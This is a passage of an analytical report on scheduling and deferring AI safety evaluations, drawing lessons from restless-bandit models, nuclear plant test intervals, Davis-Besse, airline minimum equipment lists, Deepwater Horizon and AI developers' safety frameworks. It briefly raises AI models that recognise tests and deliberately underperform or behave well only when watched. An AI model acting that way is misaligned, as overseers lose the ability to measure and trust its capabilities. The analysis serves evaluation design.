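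In the late 1980s Peter Whittle studied what happens when the machines keep changing even when the gambler isn't playing them. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reviews the research that followed. Whittle's examples included using aircraft to track enemy submarines, which keep moving when nobody is watching them. Later researchers applied the model to refreshing stored copies of web pages and to deciding which prisoners in the United States to treat first for hepatitis C.

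Exact solutions are usually impractical to compute because a planner has to consider every combination of states. Ten systems with five possible levels of risk each have nearly ten million combinations. Whittle proposed a shortcut that scores each system separately. The score is the size of the reward for leaving a system alone that would make waiting as attractive as evaluating it now. The planner then evaluates the systems with the highest scores first.

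For hidden faults, the square-root rule provides a rough version of this score. Solving its formula for the price of an evaluation gives the highest price worth paying t months after the last one, where λ is again the fault rate and L the monthly loss from a fault:

score = λLt²/2

Suppose one system has a λL of $100,000 and was last evaluated two months ago, while another has a λL of $25,000 and was last evaluated five months ago. Their scores are $200,000 and $312,500, so the second system goes first despite its lower λL. If the team evaluates neither for another month, both scores reach $450,000, and after that the first system is ahead. This version assumes perfect tests and equal amounts of work. If the work differs, the company can divide each score by the weeks needed.

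*A near-optimal maintenance policy for automated DR devices* (2014) tested Whittle's shortcut in a simulation of repair crews maintaining devices that adjust electricity use to demand. The crews had to infer which devices had failed from noisy meter readings. For reasonable levels of noise, the shortcut came within 3.95 percent of the best possible policy.

The shortcut can fail badly when crews can't interrupt a job. *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007) gives an example with two machines and one crew. The shortcut sends the crew to a broken machine that takes a very long time to repair, and the other machine sits broken for most of that time. Ignoring the slow machine would be better. A six-month uplift trial that occupied every tester would create the same problem, so it makes sense to keep some testers free for short, urgent evaluations.

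Akbarzadeh, Adulyasak and Delage (2024) also object that a rule based on average cost might postpone maintenance on many machines at once and leave them to fail together. In *Risk-Aware Decision Making in Restless Bandits*, they adjust the score to penalise bad outcomes more heavily.

The three researchers compared the adjusted score with Whittle's original in 1,134 simulated maintenance problems. Over a short period, the adjusted score did better in 95 percent of them, by 20 percent on average. Over a long period, it did better in only 65 percent. Both results use the measure that the adjusted score was designed to improve, which favours it. The maintenance model also assumes that machines break down independently, so it doesn't cover a fault that many AI systems get from the same underlying AI model.

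### Dropping the hardest tasks

Testers with too little money or time must also choose among the tasks within a single evaluation. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modeled theoretically what happens when tests are scarce at some levels of danger. They place all dangers on one scale of severity and give each level a test sensitivity, the rate at which tests detect that a system has reached it. They assume that tests never raise false alarms and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of the system's danger, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

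If tests have a constant sensitivity k, the chance that they have missed a system x levels past a danger threshold is e^(−kx). In one illustration, danger is scored from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one level per period. With high sensitivity, tests detect the crossing after half a period on average. With a quarter of that sensitivity, the average lag is 1.5 periods, and tests have nearly a 10 percent chance of never detecting the crossing.

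Bova and colleagues then let sensitivity collapse above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of resources to build harder tests. The less sensitive tests had a 40 percent chance of never detecting the crossing. Their average lag fell to 1.27 periods because it includes only the crossings that tests eventually detected. A developer that reports only its average lag could therefore seem to improve as its tests get worse.

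Concentrating the tests far above the threshold lengthened the average lag by about one period and left evaluators with little idea of how fast the danger was rising. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current level of AI and tests for more severe dangers. They concede that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that the sensitivity of real evaluations is hard to work out from published results.

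*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) uses METR's data on long tasks to simulate evaluations with limited budgets. The simulation assumes that the length of task a model can complete doubles about every seven months from 2025 to 2030. From the same data, Bova estimates that a model's attempt at a task costs roughly twice as much when the task takes a human twice as long.

In the simulation, a full evaluation includes tasks that the model solves anywhere from 10 to 90 percent of the time. It requires an amount of resources C, and the evaluators have an amount R, which is at most C. When R is less than C, they drop the hardest tasks first, which also require the most resources.

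For example, suppose a full evaluation has the same number of tasks in each doubling of length from 15 minutes to 16 hours. Half the budget would cover tasks up to about 8 hours, and a tenth would cover tasks up to about 1.8 hours. The cost of the full evaluation also rises as models improve. If task length and cost both double every seven months, a budget that covers the full evaluation today will cover half of it in seven months and a quarter in fourteen.

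Bova compared two ways of estimating a model's ability from the remaining tasks. The logistic estimator, which METR uses, fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures to find its time horizon. The danger threshold was 2²⁰ seconds of human work, or about 12 days. The other estimator, a weighted score, adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty and gives harder levels more weight. Bova meant it to represent the usual practice of reporting the share of tasks a model solves. Its threshold, about 62.5, is the score of a model that has just reached the 12-day threshold.

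The logistic estimator detected the crossing at about the right time even with large budget cuts. The weighted score was on time only when the budget was close to full. With smaller budgets, detection came later and the chance of missing the crossing entirely grew. Bova calls these lags substantial and presents them as shifts in the detection curves rather than in months.

The weighted score does badly because dropping hard tasks lowers the highest possible score. Suppose a test has five levels worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and a score of 10 out of 15 counts as dangerous. If evaluators drop the top two levels, a model that solves everything left scores 6, so no model can reach the threshold. A developer that shortens a test this way has to lower the threshold too.

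The simulation probably overstates how well the logistic estimator works. The simulated models follow the same type of curve that the estimator fits, and Bova gave all of them the same slope, although the slopes in METR's data vary considerably. The estimator also needs tasks that the model fails, and METR was running out of those by early 2026. Bova recommends the logistic estimator where it is appropriate, but it works only if testers know how difficult each task is.

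### Cheap tests before costly ones

A team can also save time by running a simple test first and a thorough one only if the simple test doesn't settle the question. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, propose this so that European regulators can get useful information without overburdening developers. They argue that a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed in the real world. If the first test is inconclusive or saturated, or suggests a higher risk, evaluators move on to more realistic tests with more time and tools until they are confident enough in their estimate.

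Mougan and colleagues give the example of a criminal who wants to use an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is a cheap test that points the model to the sections of code where testers have planted flaws. Failing despite this help is informative, but passing is only a weak sign of danger, because real attackers don't get the same help. BountyBench is closer to professional security work but requires testers to set up several systems. CyberGym covers more flaws of more kinds and appears to be the most expensive of the three. A regulator could require only HonestCyberEval unless there were signs of higher risk.

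The time a short screening test saves depends on how many systems it clears. Suppose a full evaluation takes 20 tester-days and the team has 80 tester-days a month, enough for four. If each system first gets a two-day screening test, the team can handle five systems a month as long as screening clears at least three in ten. If screening clears fewer than one in ten, it takes more time than it saves. The strongest models may rarely fail a simple test, so it would clear few of them and probably save the most time on weaker ones.

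Cheap tests may also clear dangerous models by giving them too few resources. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap evaluations can understate a model's cyberattack capabilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms would also pass the screening.

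Simple attacks can quickly identify weak safeguards but can't show that a safeguard is strong. If a simple attack gets past a filter, testers don't need a more elaborate one to confirm that the filter is weak. If the simple attack fails, a better one may still succeed.

Testers can apply the same idea within one evaluation by repeating the scenarios that look most likely to reveal serious failures. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that does this for AI agents. With 6 percent of the usual number of trials, it found 86 percent of what a perfectly informed tester could have found, and 3.5 times as much as spreading the same trials evenly. But the method relies on a score for how harmful each failure would be, and a wrong score would take trials away from important scenarios. According to the paper, a scenario with few trials also remains unexamined and has not been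 verified as safe.

### One system for a whole family

When several systems run on the same model, a company can test one thoroughly and the rest lightly. How much this helps depends on how many of the faults come from the shared model. In the earlier example of ten systems, the proportion was a tenth, and a clean result for one revealed little about the other nine. If the proportion were nine-tenths, the same result would lower the expected number of faulty systems among the nine from 0.45 to about 0.05.

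For dangerous capabilities, it is best to test the system with the most computing power, tools and permissions, because a weaker version is less likely to succeed where the strongest one fails. OpenAI did the reverse when it relied on the ordinary GPT-5's results for the more powerful Pro version. For safeguards, it is best to test the system with the weakest protection, which may be a different system.

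Testing one system in a family can still miss faults that come from changes to the others. In October 2026 AISI assessed open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective, but its effect didn't necessarily last after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Testers would therefore learn little from the original model about a version that someone had fine-tuned on the missing material. Each member of a family needs at least a short test of how it differs from the one that testers examined.

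### Automated evaluators

Automation reduces the time people spend on each evaluation. Suppose 8 of the 20 tester-days go to running tests and grading answers, and software takes over all of that. Each evaluation then takes 12 tester-days, so the team can finish nearly seven a month instead of four. With five new evaluations a month, the team would clear a backlog of twelve in about seven months.

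Faster software cannot shorten the remaining 12 days, because people still have to design new tests, run uplift trials, interpret unclear results and decide what to do about them. A company that automates whatever it can may shrink its backlog quickly but be left with the slow evaluations.

Automated graders can miss faults that they share with the systems they grade, so people should check a random sample of graded answers, including those marked safe. If they check only the answers marked dangerous, they will find false alarms but not missed faults.

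More thorough automated testing may also create more work. The team can complete nearly seven evaluations a month, and five new ones come due. If one evaluation in five leads to a retest, the total is 6.25 a month and the team can keep up. If better automated attacks raise that rate to one in three, the total is 7.5 and the backlog grows again. A backlog of retests is safer than a backlog of systems that nobody has examined, because the company knows which feature is faulty and can switch it off until the retest is done.

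## What happened when other industries postponed safety tests?

Operators of nuclear plants, aircraft and drilling rigs also run short of time for safety checks. Over decades, their regulators have written rules on who may postpone a check, for how long and on what conditions, and investigators have documented accidents that followed postponed checks.

### Longer test intervals at nuclear plants

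Nuclear plant staff regularly test standby pumps, valves and generators for hidden faults, and the plant's operating licence used to set how often they did this. Under the method in *Risk-Informed Technical Specifications Initiative 5b* (2007), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade body, the licence still lists the required tests, but the plant sets most of the intervals itself.

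To lengthen an interval, engineers enter the new value in the plant's risk model, which combines equipment failure rates with the accidents that could follow. The model converts the extra chance of a broken pump into added risk of two outcomes, and that risk has to stay below these limits:

| | Damage to the reactor core | Large early release of radioactivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added by one changed interval | 1 in 1,000,000 per year | 1 in 10,000,000 per year |
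| Added by all changed intervals together | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 1,000,000 per year |
| Plant's total risk | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year |

The engineers then triple the equipment's failure rate and calculate again, because a pessimistic estimate for typical equipment is about three times the average one. Suppose, for illustration, that a pump develops a hidden fault once in 1,000 months, and that an emergency in which a broken pump would lead to core damage occurs once in 10,000 years. Moving from monthly to yearly tests adds about 0.55 in a million to the yearly risk, which is within the limit. With the failure rate tripled, it adds 1.65 in a million, which exceeds the limit. The plant could choose a shorter interval or argue to its review panel that the tripled rate is unrealistic.

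The panel of plant managers and engineers must record its reasons. Afterwards the plant monitors the equipment. If the longer interval contributes to a failed test, the panel returns to the old interval. Before lengthening an interval a second time, the plant needs three satisfactory tests in a row, or two if the interval is already longer than six months.

The method also covers when to test paired equipment, such as two pumps. If staff test both pumps on the same day, the average chance that both have broken independently is λ²T²/3, where λ is the fault rate and T is the interval between tests. If they test one pump halfway between tests of the other, the chance falls by 37.5 percent, to 5λ²T²/24, with the same number of tests. NEI notes that these independent failures usually matter much less than failures with a common cause. Staggering the tests roughly halves the chance that a common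 cause has broken both pumps, because a test of either pump can reveal the shared fault.

An AI developer could copy this at no cost. Suppose ten systems run on one model and each is evaluated once a year. If all ten evaluations take place in January, a new fault in the model stays in use for six months on average. Spreading them evenly over the year cuts the average to about 18 days, provided any one of the evaluations would find the fault and the developer then repairs all ten systems.

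The nuclear limits have a gap, though, because a plant that has updated its risk model may stop counting any test-interval change that adds less than a 1-in-20-million yearly chance of core damage. Two hundred changes just under that threshold would add about as much risk as the combined limit allows without appearing in the running total, although the plant's total risk would still include them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also observed in its guidance that proposed changes typically relaxed repair times or test frequencies.

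The regulator also does not approve each change. According to NEI's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks*, the commission withdrew an earlier violation finding and agreed that plants may set these test frequencies without its oversight. The dispute affected 270 changes. Under the inspection procedure that NRC (2026) issued in May, inspectors should still consider reviewing tests whose intervals a plant has changed.

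### Seven weeks at Davis-Besse

In 2001, workers at a nuclear plant in South Carolina found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked operators of similar plants to inspect their own tubes by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked to wait until it refuelled at the end of March 2002.

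GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the US Congress's auditors, describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant delay a shutdown for inspection. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, then accepted a compromise date of February 16. Three weeks after that date, with the plant shut, its operator, FirstEnergy, found that leaking coolant had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor's six-inch steel lid. The coolant was being held in by a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick that was not designed to hold pressure.

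The NRC had calculated the risk of waiting. It estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a cracked tube would cause a serious leak, and a 1 in 370 chance that such a leak would damage the core. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 18,500 per year. For the seven weeks, the NRC reported a risk of about 1 in 200,000, although scaling the yearly figure to seven weeks gives closer to 1 in 140,000.

GAO and the NRC disagreed about whether that was acceptable. The yearly figure was more than five times the level above which the NRC generally refuses a permanent change. NRC (2004) replied that nobody had proposed running the plant for a year, so the figure had to be scaled down to the seven weeks, which brought it within the guidelines. GAO answered that the NRC's separate guidance for temporary relaxations suggests a limit of 1 in 2 million, and that the scaled figure was ten times that limit.

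Both methods are defensible, but the result depended on which one was used. Scaling the risk by the length of the delay makes almost any danger acceptable if the delay is short enough. An AI company that sets a limit on deferral therefore has to say in advance whether the limit applies to the risk per year or to the risk over the whole delay.

The larger error was that the calculation covered tubes that might break off but not corrosion of the lid. GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, concluded that this omission made the estimate too low, and that a proper estimate of its uncertainty would have made it of questionable value. The NRC replied that it had understood the lid to be clean, and that leaks at the six similar plants had left only dry deposits that didn't corrode the steel. The equivalent for an AI system is a kind of failure that testers haven't listed, and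 tripling the fault rates of the listed ones doesn't account for it.

FirstEnergy had offered compensating measures, temporary steps to reduce risk until the inspection. It lowered the reactor's temperature by seven degrees Fahrenheit, which one NRC official called "window dressing" because it could hardly affect cracks in seven weeks. NRC staff did value the company's offer to assign an operator to start emergency cooling, but after approving the delay, they learned that this operator would also have ordinary duties. Similarly, an AI company might promise that a person will review the chatbot's emails, but assign the task to someone who already has a full-time job.

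The NRC kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision, and it sent FirstEnergy its reasons a year later. The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had agreed largely to spare the company money. According to ENR, a construction trade magazine, the commission's chairman, Richard Meserve, called that report "seriously inaccurate and misleading." GAO couldn't settle the matter because the records supported neither side, though a dated note with one person's name on it might have settled it.

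The postponement let the reactor run for seven more weeks with a badly weakened lid, but it did not cause the hole. GAO judged that the corrosion had probably taken several years, and the NRC pointed out that a December shutdown would have found the same damage.

The more serious omissions came earlier. The NRC had dropped its inspections of plants' corrosion programmes because inspectors, busy with higher priorities, had rarely carried them out. Any ranking that always puts the same item last carries this risk. The NRC had also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, which meant fewer inspections. The agency's limit on unexplained leaks was one gallon a minute, too high to catch the leak beside the hole, which FirstEnergy later estimated at 0.025 gallons a minute.

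### Aircraft that fly with broken parts

Airlines may fly with certain equipment out of order if a document called a minimum equipment list (MEL) allows it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes how these lists work in *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023). The FAA approves a master list for each type of aircraft, and each airline writes its own version, which may be stricter but not looser. If a part needed for airworthiness isn't on the list, it must be working before the aircraft takes off.

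Each item has a repair deadline, counted from the day after someone records the fault:

| Category | Time allowed for repair | Extensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Stated separately for each item | Only from the FAA |
| B | 3 days | Airline may grant one of up to 3 days, then only the FAA |
| C | 10 days | Airline may grant one of up to 10 days, then only the FAA |
| D | 120 days | Only from the FAA |

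An airline that grants its own extension should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the FAA can withdraw the privilege if the airline abuses it. A category C fault can stay unrepaired for at most 20 days without approval from outside the airline.

Most items also come with conditions. An aircraft without a working landing light may be allowed to fly only by day, and one without working de-icing equipment only where ice won't form. Some faults require a mechanic to disconnect the part first, or the crew to follow a different procedure. When someone proposes a new item for the master list, the FAA wants to know what the next most critical failure would be, because an aircraft that is safe with one broken part may not be safe with two.

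The airline also has to track its deferrals. Supervisors review how many each aircraft has, along with the reason, length and expected repair date for each one. The airline needs a plan for having the parts and staff ready. A separate permission lets airlines lengthen some maintenance intervals, but FAA (2020) excludes deadlines on the list from it, along with the agency's own safety orders and the fixed lifetimes of parts.

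These rules deal with faults that the airline already knows about. Deferring an AI evaluation usually delays the search for faults, and aviation allows shorter delays for that. Some older airliners need an inspection at least every seven years, and the FAA may allow up to 90 more days if an unforeseen scheduling conflict arises, according to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile. That extends the interval by about 3.5 percent, whereas the time allowed for a category B or C repair can be doubled. The stricter limit makes sense because an airline can restrict flights to account for a known fault, such as by keeping an aircraft with a broken light on the ground at night, but it can't do that for a crack that nobody has found.

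### Software tools that lose their approval

Aviation also has rules for when an old approval still counts. Companies that write flight software use other software to check it, and the DO-330 standard governs how they qualify these tools. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the standard's three cases. If the tool, its requirements and its surroundings are unchanged, the approval stands. If only the surroundings have changed, the approval stands once the company shows that the new surroundings are equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the company must requalify only the parts that an analysis of the change identifies.

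In the second case, the old approval lapses unless the company shows that it still holds. AI companies usually treat a passed evaluation the opposite way. Under a rule like DO-330's, OpenAI would have needed evidence before release that the ordinary GPT-5's results also held for the Pro version, such as both versions' scores on a sample of the tests. The rule doesn't require a full retest after every change. A change matters if it could alter the link between the tool's output and the safety claim that relies on it, however small the change looks.

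Zietsman accepts that aviation's methods don't work for AI systems as a whole. The main standard for flight software, DO-178C, requires engineers to trace every line of code to a written requirement and every requirement to a test. Nobody can do that with a trained model's weights, and a model can give different answers to the same question. He proposes applying aviation's rules to the written instructions that govern an AI system, because a document doesn't change unless someone edits it. In a sample of 34 such documents, none stated when it would expire or what would trigger a review.

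Zietsman designed the scoring system himself and acknowledges that this makes the result partly circular. The scorers were five AI models from two families, which may share mistakes. But it is easy to check whether a document contains an expiry condition, so the zero for that item is more believable than the finer scores. A larger doubt is that an expiry date on the instructions does nothing to control the model that follows them. Zietsman answers that the date gives a person a reason to look again.

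A safety argument can also expire when one of its assumptions stops holding, which neither a calendar nor a list of changes would catch. Engineers checked a collision-avoidance system for drones by comparing its neural network's outputs with a table of correct responses for every possible input. The check assumes perfect sensors and other aircraft that cooperate. If either assumption fails in service, the safety argument fails, even though the network still matches the table. An AI evaluation that assumes attackers are amateurs could expire in the same way.

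### The Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer

A blowout preventer is a stack of valves on the seabed that is supposed to seal an oil well in an emergency. On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig lost control of a well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the blowout preventer failed. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* reports 11 deaths, 17 serious injuries and about 4 million barrels of oil and gas released.

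The preventer was overdue for recertification, in which workers take the whole device apart and repair it. The industry standard, which the regulator enforced, called for recertification every three to five years. Neftegaz.ru's *Transocean Accused Over Gulf Well Maintenance* reports testimony from Mark Hay, who supervised undersea equipment for the rig's owner, Transocean, that the preventer had entered service in 2001. The work was therefore due by 2006 at the latest, and it was more than three years late when the accident happened.

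SEJ, a news digest for environmental journalists, reported Hay's explanation that the company hadn't recertified the device because it was constantly maintaining it. Recertification could keep the device out of the water for three months, and a rig that stood idle that long every five years would lose 5 percent of its working time. Constant maintenance is reasonable, but it covers only the parts workers can reach without dismantling the device. AI developers make a similar trade-off when they run frequent automated tests instead of a long uplift trial.

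Nobody with authority stopped the rig when Transocean missed its deadline, and nobody tracked how long it was overdue. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* notes that an inspection did not catch that the blowout preventer lacked certification. BP, Transocean and government regulators all believed the rig was in safe working order. The maintenance software had been issuing duplicate and wrong instructions, and the rig had never been in dry dock, which may have delayed repairs that workers could do only on shore.

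It is uncertain whether recertification would have prevented the disaster. According to the shipping news site gCaptain, the Chemical Safety Board warned that the defects it found could go undetected in preventers in use on other rigs. The board also wanted operators to test each part separately, because a working backup can hide the failure of the part it backs up. Testers of AI safeguards face the same problem. If they attack only the finished chatbot, a filter that blocks every attack can hide that the model behind it no longer refuses harmful requests.

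The Deepwater Horizon crew also ran one safety test on schedule and misread it. On the day of the blowout, they checked whether the cement was sealing the well, got a pressure reading that should have worried them, and accepted a colleague's explanation for it. BP's managers later said the effect he described does not exist. Four months earlier, a Transocean crew in the North Sea had relied on a barrier that passed a similar test and then failed. Transocean's review found that the passed test had made people less alert to the danger. There is no sign that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon saw the resulting advisory.

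*Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016) set new federal rules for blowout preventers and well control. BSEE, the offshore safety regulator, issued the rules after working through the recommendations of four groups of investigators.

### Does overdue work cause accidents?

The National Commission's lawyers traced every technical failure at the well to bad management. They found confusion over who was responsible for what, and one BP manager described the arrangement as "we are all accountable." Bad managers may both postpone maintenance and make other dangerous decisions. Overdue maintenance would then be common at sites that have accidents, even if it didn't cause the accidents.

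A hypothetical example shows how much poor management can inflate the apparent risk of overdue work. Suppose that 20 of 100 sites are badly run. Half of the badly run sites have overdue work, and a tenth of the well-run ones do. A badly run site has a 10 percent chance of an accident each year and a well-run one a 1 percent chance, whether or not any work is overdue. The 18 sites with overdue work would then have an average accident risk of 6 percent, and the other 82 about 2 percent. Sites with overdue work would have nearly three times the risk of the others, but clearing that work would prevent no accidents because the difference comes entirely from how the sites are run.

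Investigators can better judge whether a postponed check contributed to an accident by asking whether it would have found the fault in time to prevent the harm. At Davis-Besse the postponed inspection did find the fault, but the fault was older than the postponement. On the Deepwater Horizon the overdue check was on the blowout preventer, the device that failed, which makes a causal link more plausible. But the commission's lawyers called the preventer's maintenance only a potential issue, and they had no reason to think that any other maintenance problem contributed. Reports on AI incidents could help by listing which evaluations were overdue at the time and whether any of them covered the fault.

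Even if overdue work is only a symptom, counting it lets a regulator with few inspectors start with the sites that have the most. The count stops being informative once managers try to improve the number itself, for instance by moving deadlines.

### An aviation-style list for a chatbot

The maker of the imaginary chatbot could write its own version of the airline list before it fell behind. The entries below borrow aviation's time limits purely for illustration:

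| Evaluation not yet done | Longest deferral | Condition until then | Who may extend it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden instructions in web pages, after adding email | 3 days | The user approves each email | Head of safety, once |
| Harmful requests inside long documents | 10 days | Documents limited to their January length | Head of safety, once |
| Repeat of all tests after a change in tone | 120 days | Staff read a weekly sample of answers | The board |
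| Help with weapons, after switching to a new model | None | The old model stays in use | Nobody |

Anything not on the list would have to be tested before use. If the company writes the list in advance, the head of safety can argue about the weapons test without the pressure of an imminent launch. A limit on the total would also help, as in the nuclear method, because three deferrals on one chatbot may each be acceptable but not acceptable together. The company would also need to check that its conditions work, since users who approve 40 emails a day will soon stop reading them.

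The time limits themselves don't transfer to AI. The FAA can judge that a broken part may wait ten days because manufacturers and airlines have long experience of what happens without it. Nuclear engineers can take failure rates from recognised databases or their own records, yet NEI warns that it could still take several years to show that a longer test interval hasn't made equipment less reliable. With monthly tests, a model whose successor arrived after 75 days, as GPT-6 Astra's did, would have only two results by then, and a nuclear plant needs three before it may lengthen an interval again.

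Pumps also change little from year to year, and they don't gain new abilities when somebody adds a tool. NEI's method changes only how often staff run a test. An AI developer may have to replace the test as well, because the model has become too capable for it or its attacks are out of date. Repeated passes on the old test are then no reason to wait longer between tests.

The nuclear method lengthens the interval between tests after good results and shortens it again after a failure. A pump can't recognise a test, but if an AI model behaves well only when it notices that it is being tested, the same rule would give it longer and longer periods without scrutiny. A developer who adopts the rule should therefore lengthen an interval only when monitoring of real use, as well as the test record, supports it.

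## What intervals do AI companies and governments set, and how do they justify them?

Nuclear and aviation regulators set or check the limits on postponed tests, but AI developers mostly write their own and publish them in documents with names such as "frontier safety framework" or "responsible scaling policy". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy. Anthropic's is the easiest to follow over time because the company has logged its changes since 2023 and has admitted to missing its own deadline.

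### Anthropic's move from three months to six

In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools, and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without improvements in training methods.

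Anthropic justified the fourfold rule with a calculation. It wanted its tests to give a warning well before a model became dangerous, and it aimed for a sixfold buffer. If the danger starts at 60 units of effective compute, for example, the tests should give a warning at 10. In the worst case, a model passes at just under 10 units and is next tested at just under 40. The warning then comes while the model is still a factor of 1.5 below the danger level, so training can continue while the tests run. With tests at every eightfold increase, the model could have reached nearly 80 units, past the danger level, before the next test.

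After a warning, Anthropic would pause training unless it already had stronger protections. If it learned that testers had underestimated a model already in use, it would stop offering the model to new customers and review its existing customers. The policy set no penalty for a late test. The officer in charge would report any shortfalls to the board each quarter.

According to Anthropic's log (2026), in October 2024 the company reviewed its first year and found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic defended the delay, saying that it gave teams time to get better at drawing out the model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", explaining that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones.

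This is one of the few measured deferrals in AI. By the basic formula for hidden faults, delaying one quarterly test by three days increases exposure over half a year by about 0.1 percent. The breach prompted a new rule that allows far more delay, because moving from quarterly to half-yearly tests doubles exposure if the tests find the same share of faults.

The review also found that, in one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic concluded that current methods couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. The revised policy dropped the buffer but kept the fourfold rule that had depended on it.

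The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. It aimed to complete testing and make a decision in about a month, so a decision could come about seven months after the last one.

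### Risk reports in place of a testing interval

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, commits the company to a risk report every three to six months and no longer includes the fourfold rule. Each report covers all public models and any internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports described. It describes the evaluations and safeguards and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks.

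Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of a finding that an internal model could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

Each report describes Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic allows this delay because it wants the reports to be more thorough than the system cards it publishes with new models, and it doesn't want to make last-minute changes to them. Just before the next report comes out, the latest one could describe the company as it was seven months earlier. Separate analyses would fill some of that gap, but Anthropic decides which models need them.

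One clear advantage of the new interval is that anyone can see whether a report is late. Under the old rule, the public learned of the three-day delay because Anthropic disclosed it. The policy still sets no specific penalty for lateness. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures.

Anthropic justified the rewrite by arguing that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could require expensive protections or a pause. The same incentive would also give it a reason to test late or leniently.

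Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, at first reacted badly to Anthropic dropping its pause commitment, but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would probably not have kept. They welcomed reports that cover internal models, but objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. An outside review is compulsory only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, asks for one. thezvi was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

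### What other developers promise

In its first framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. As a buffer, it also set an "alert threshold" below each capability level it considered critical. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how this buffer works for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of testing won't reach the critical level either.

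One passed test can therefore cover future models. This is efficient if the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level is larger than the capability growth between rounds. If the alert threshold were half the critical level, measured by the length of task a model can do, each round would have to start before that length had doubled since the last one.

OpenAI ties its evaluations to events. Its first framework, in 2023, called for them whenever effective compute more than doubled. The second, in April 2025, instead lists occasions for testing, such as a new frontier model, a significant change in how people can use an existing one, or an update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. This approach is consistent with OpenAI's handling of GPT-5 Pro, for which the company judged the ordinary model's results sufficient for most risks.

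*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written commitments of all twelve developers against 65 criteria, including frequency of evaluation. Anthropic got 100 percent on that criterion because it was the only company to specify both a time interval and an amount of compute. Naver, the South Korean internet company, got 90 percent for committing to evaluate every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10 percent or less.

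Microsoft promised to re-evaluate models at least every six months to see how much fine-tuning and tools had added to their abilities. The Abu Dhabi company G42 promised internal reports on its evaluations at least as often. Meta described regular exercises in which experts imagine how its models might cause harm, but didn't say how often.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. A company that clearly states a long interval could outscore one that tests often but never mentions it. The scores also go out of date. Less than three months after the study came out, Anthropic replaced the rule that had earned it full marks. Anyone scoring its present policy would have to decide whether an interval between reports counts as an interval between evaluations.

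Two other scores matter for intervals. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for monitoring changes outside their own models, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper ways of drawing out a model's abilities. These changes can make an old result misleading without any model update to trigger a new evaluation. No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.

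### What governments require

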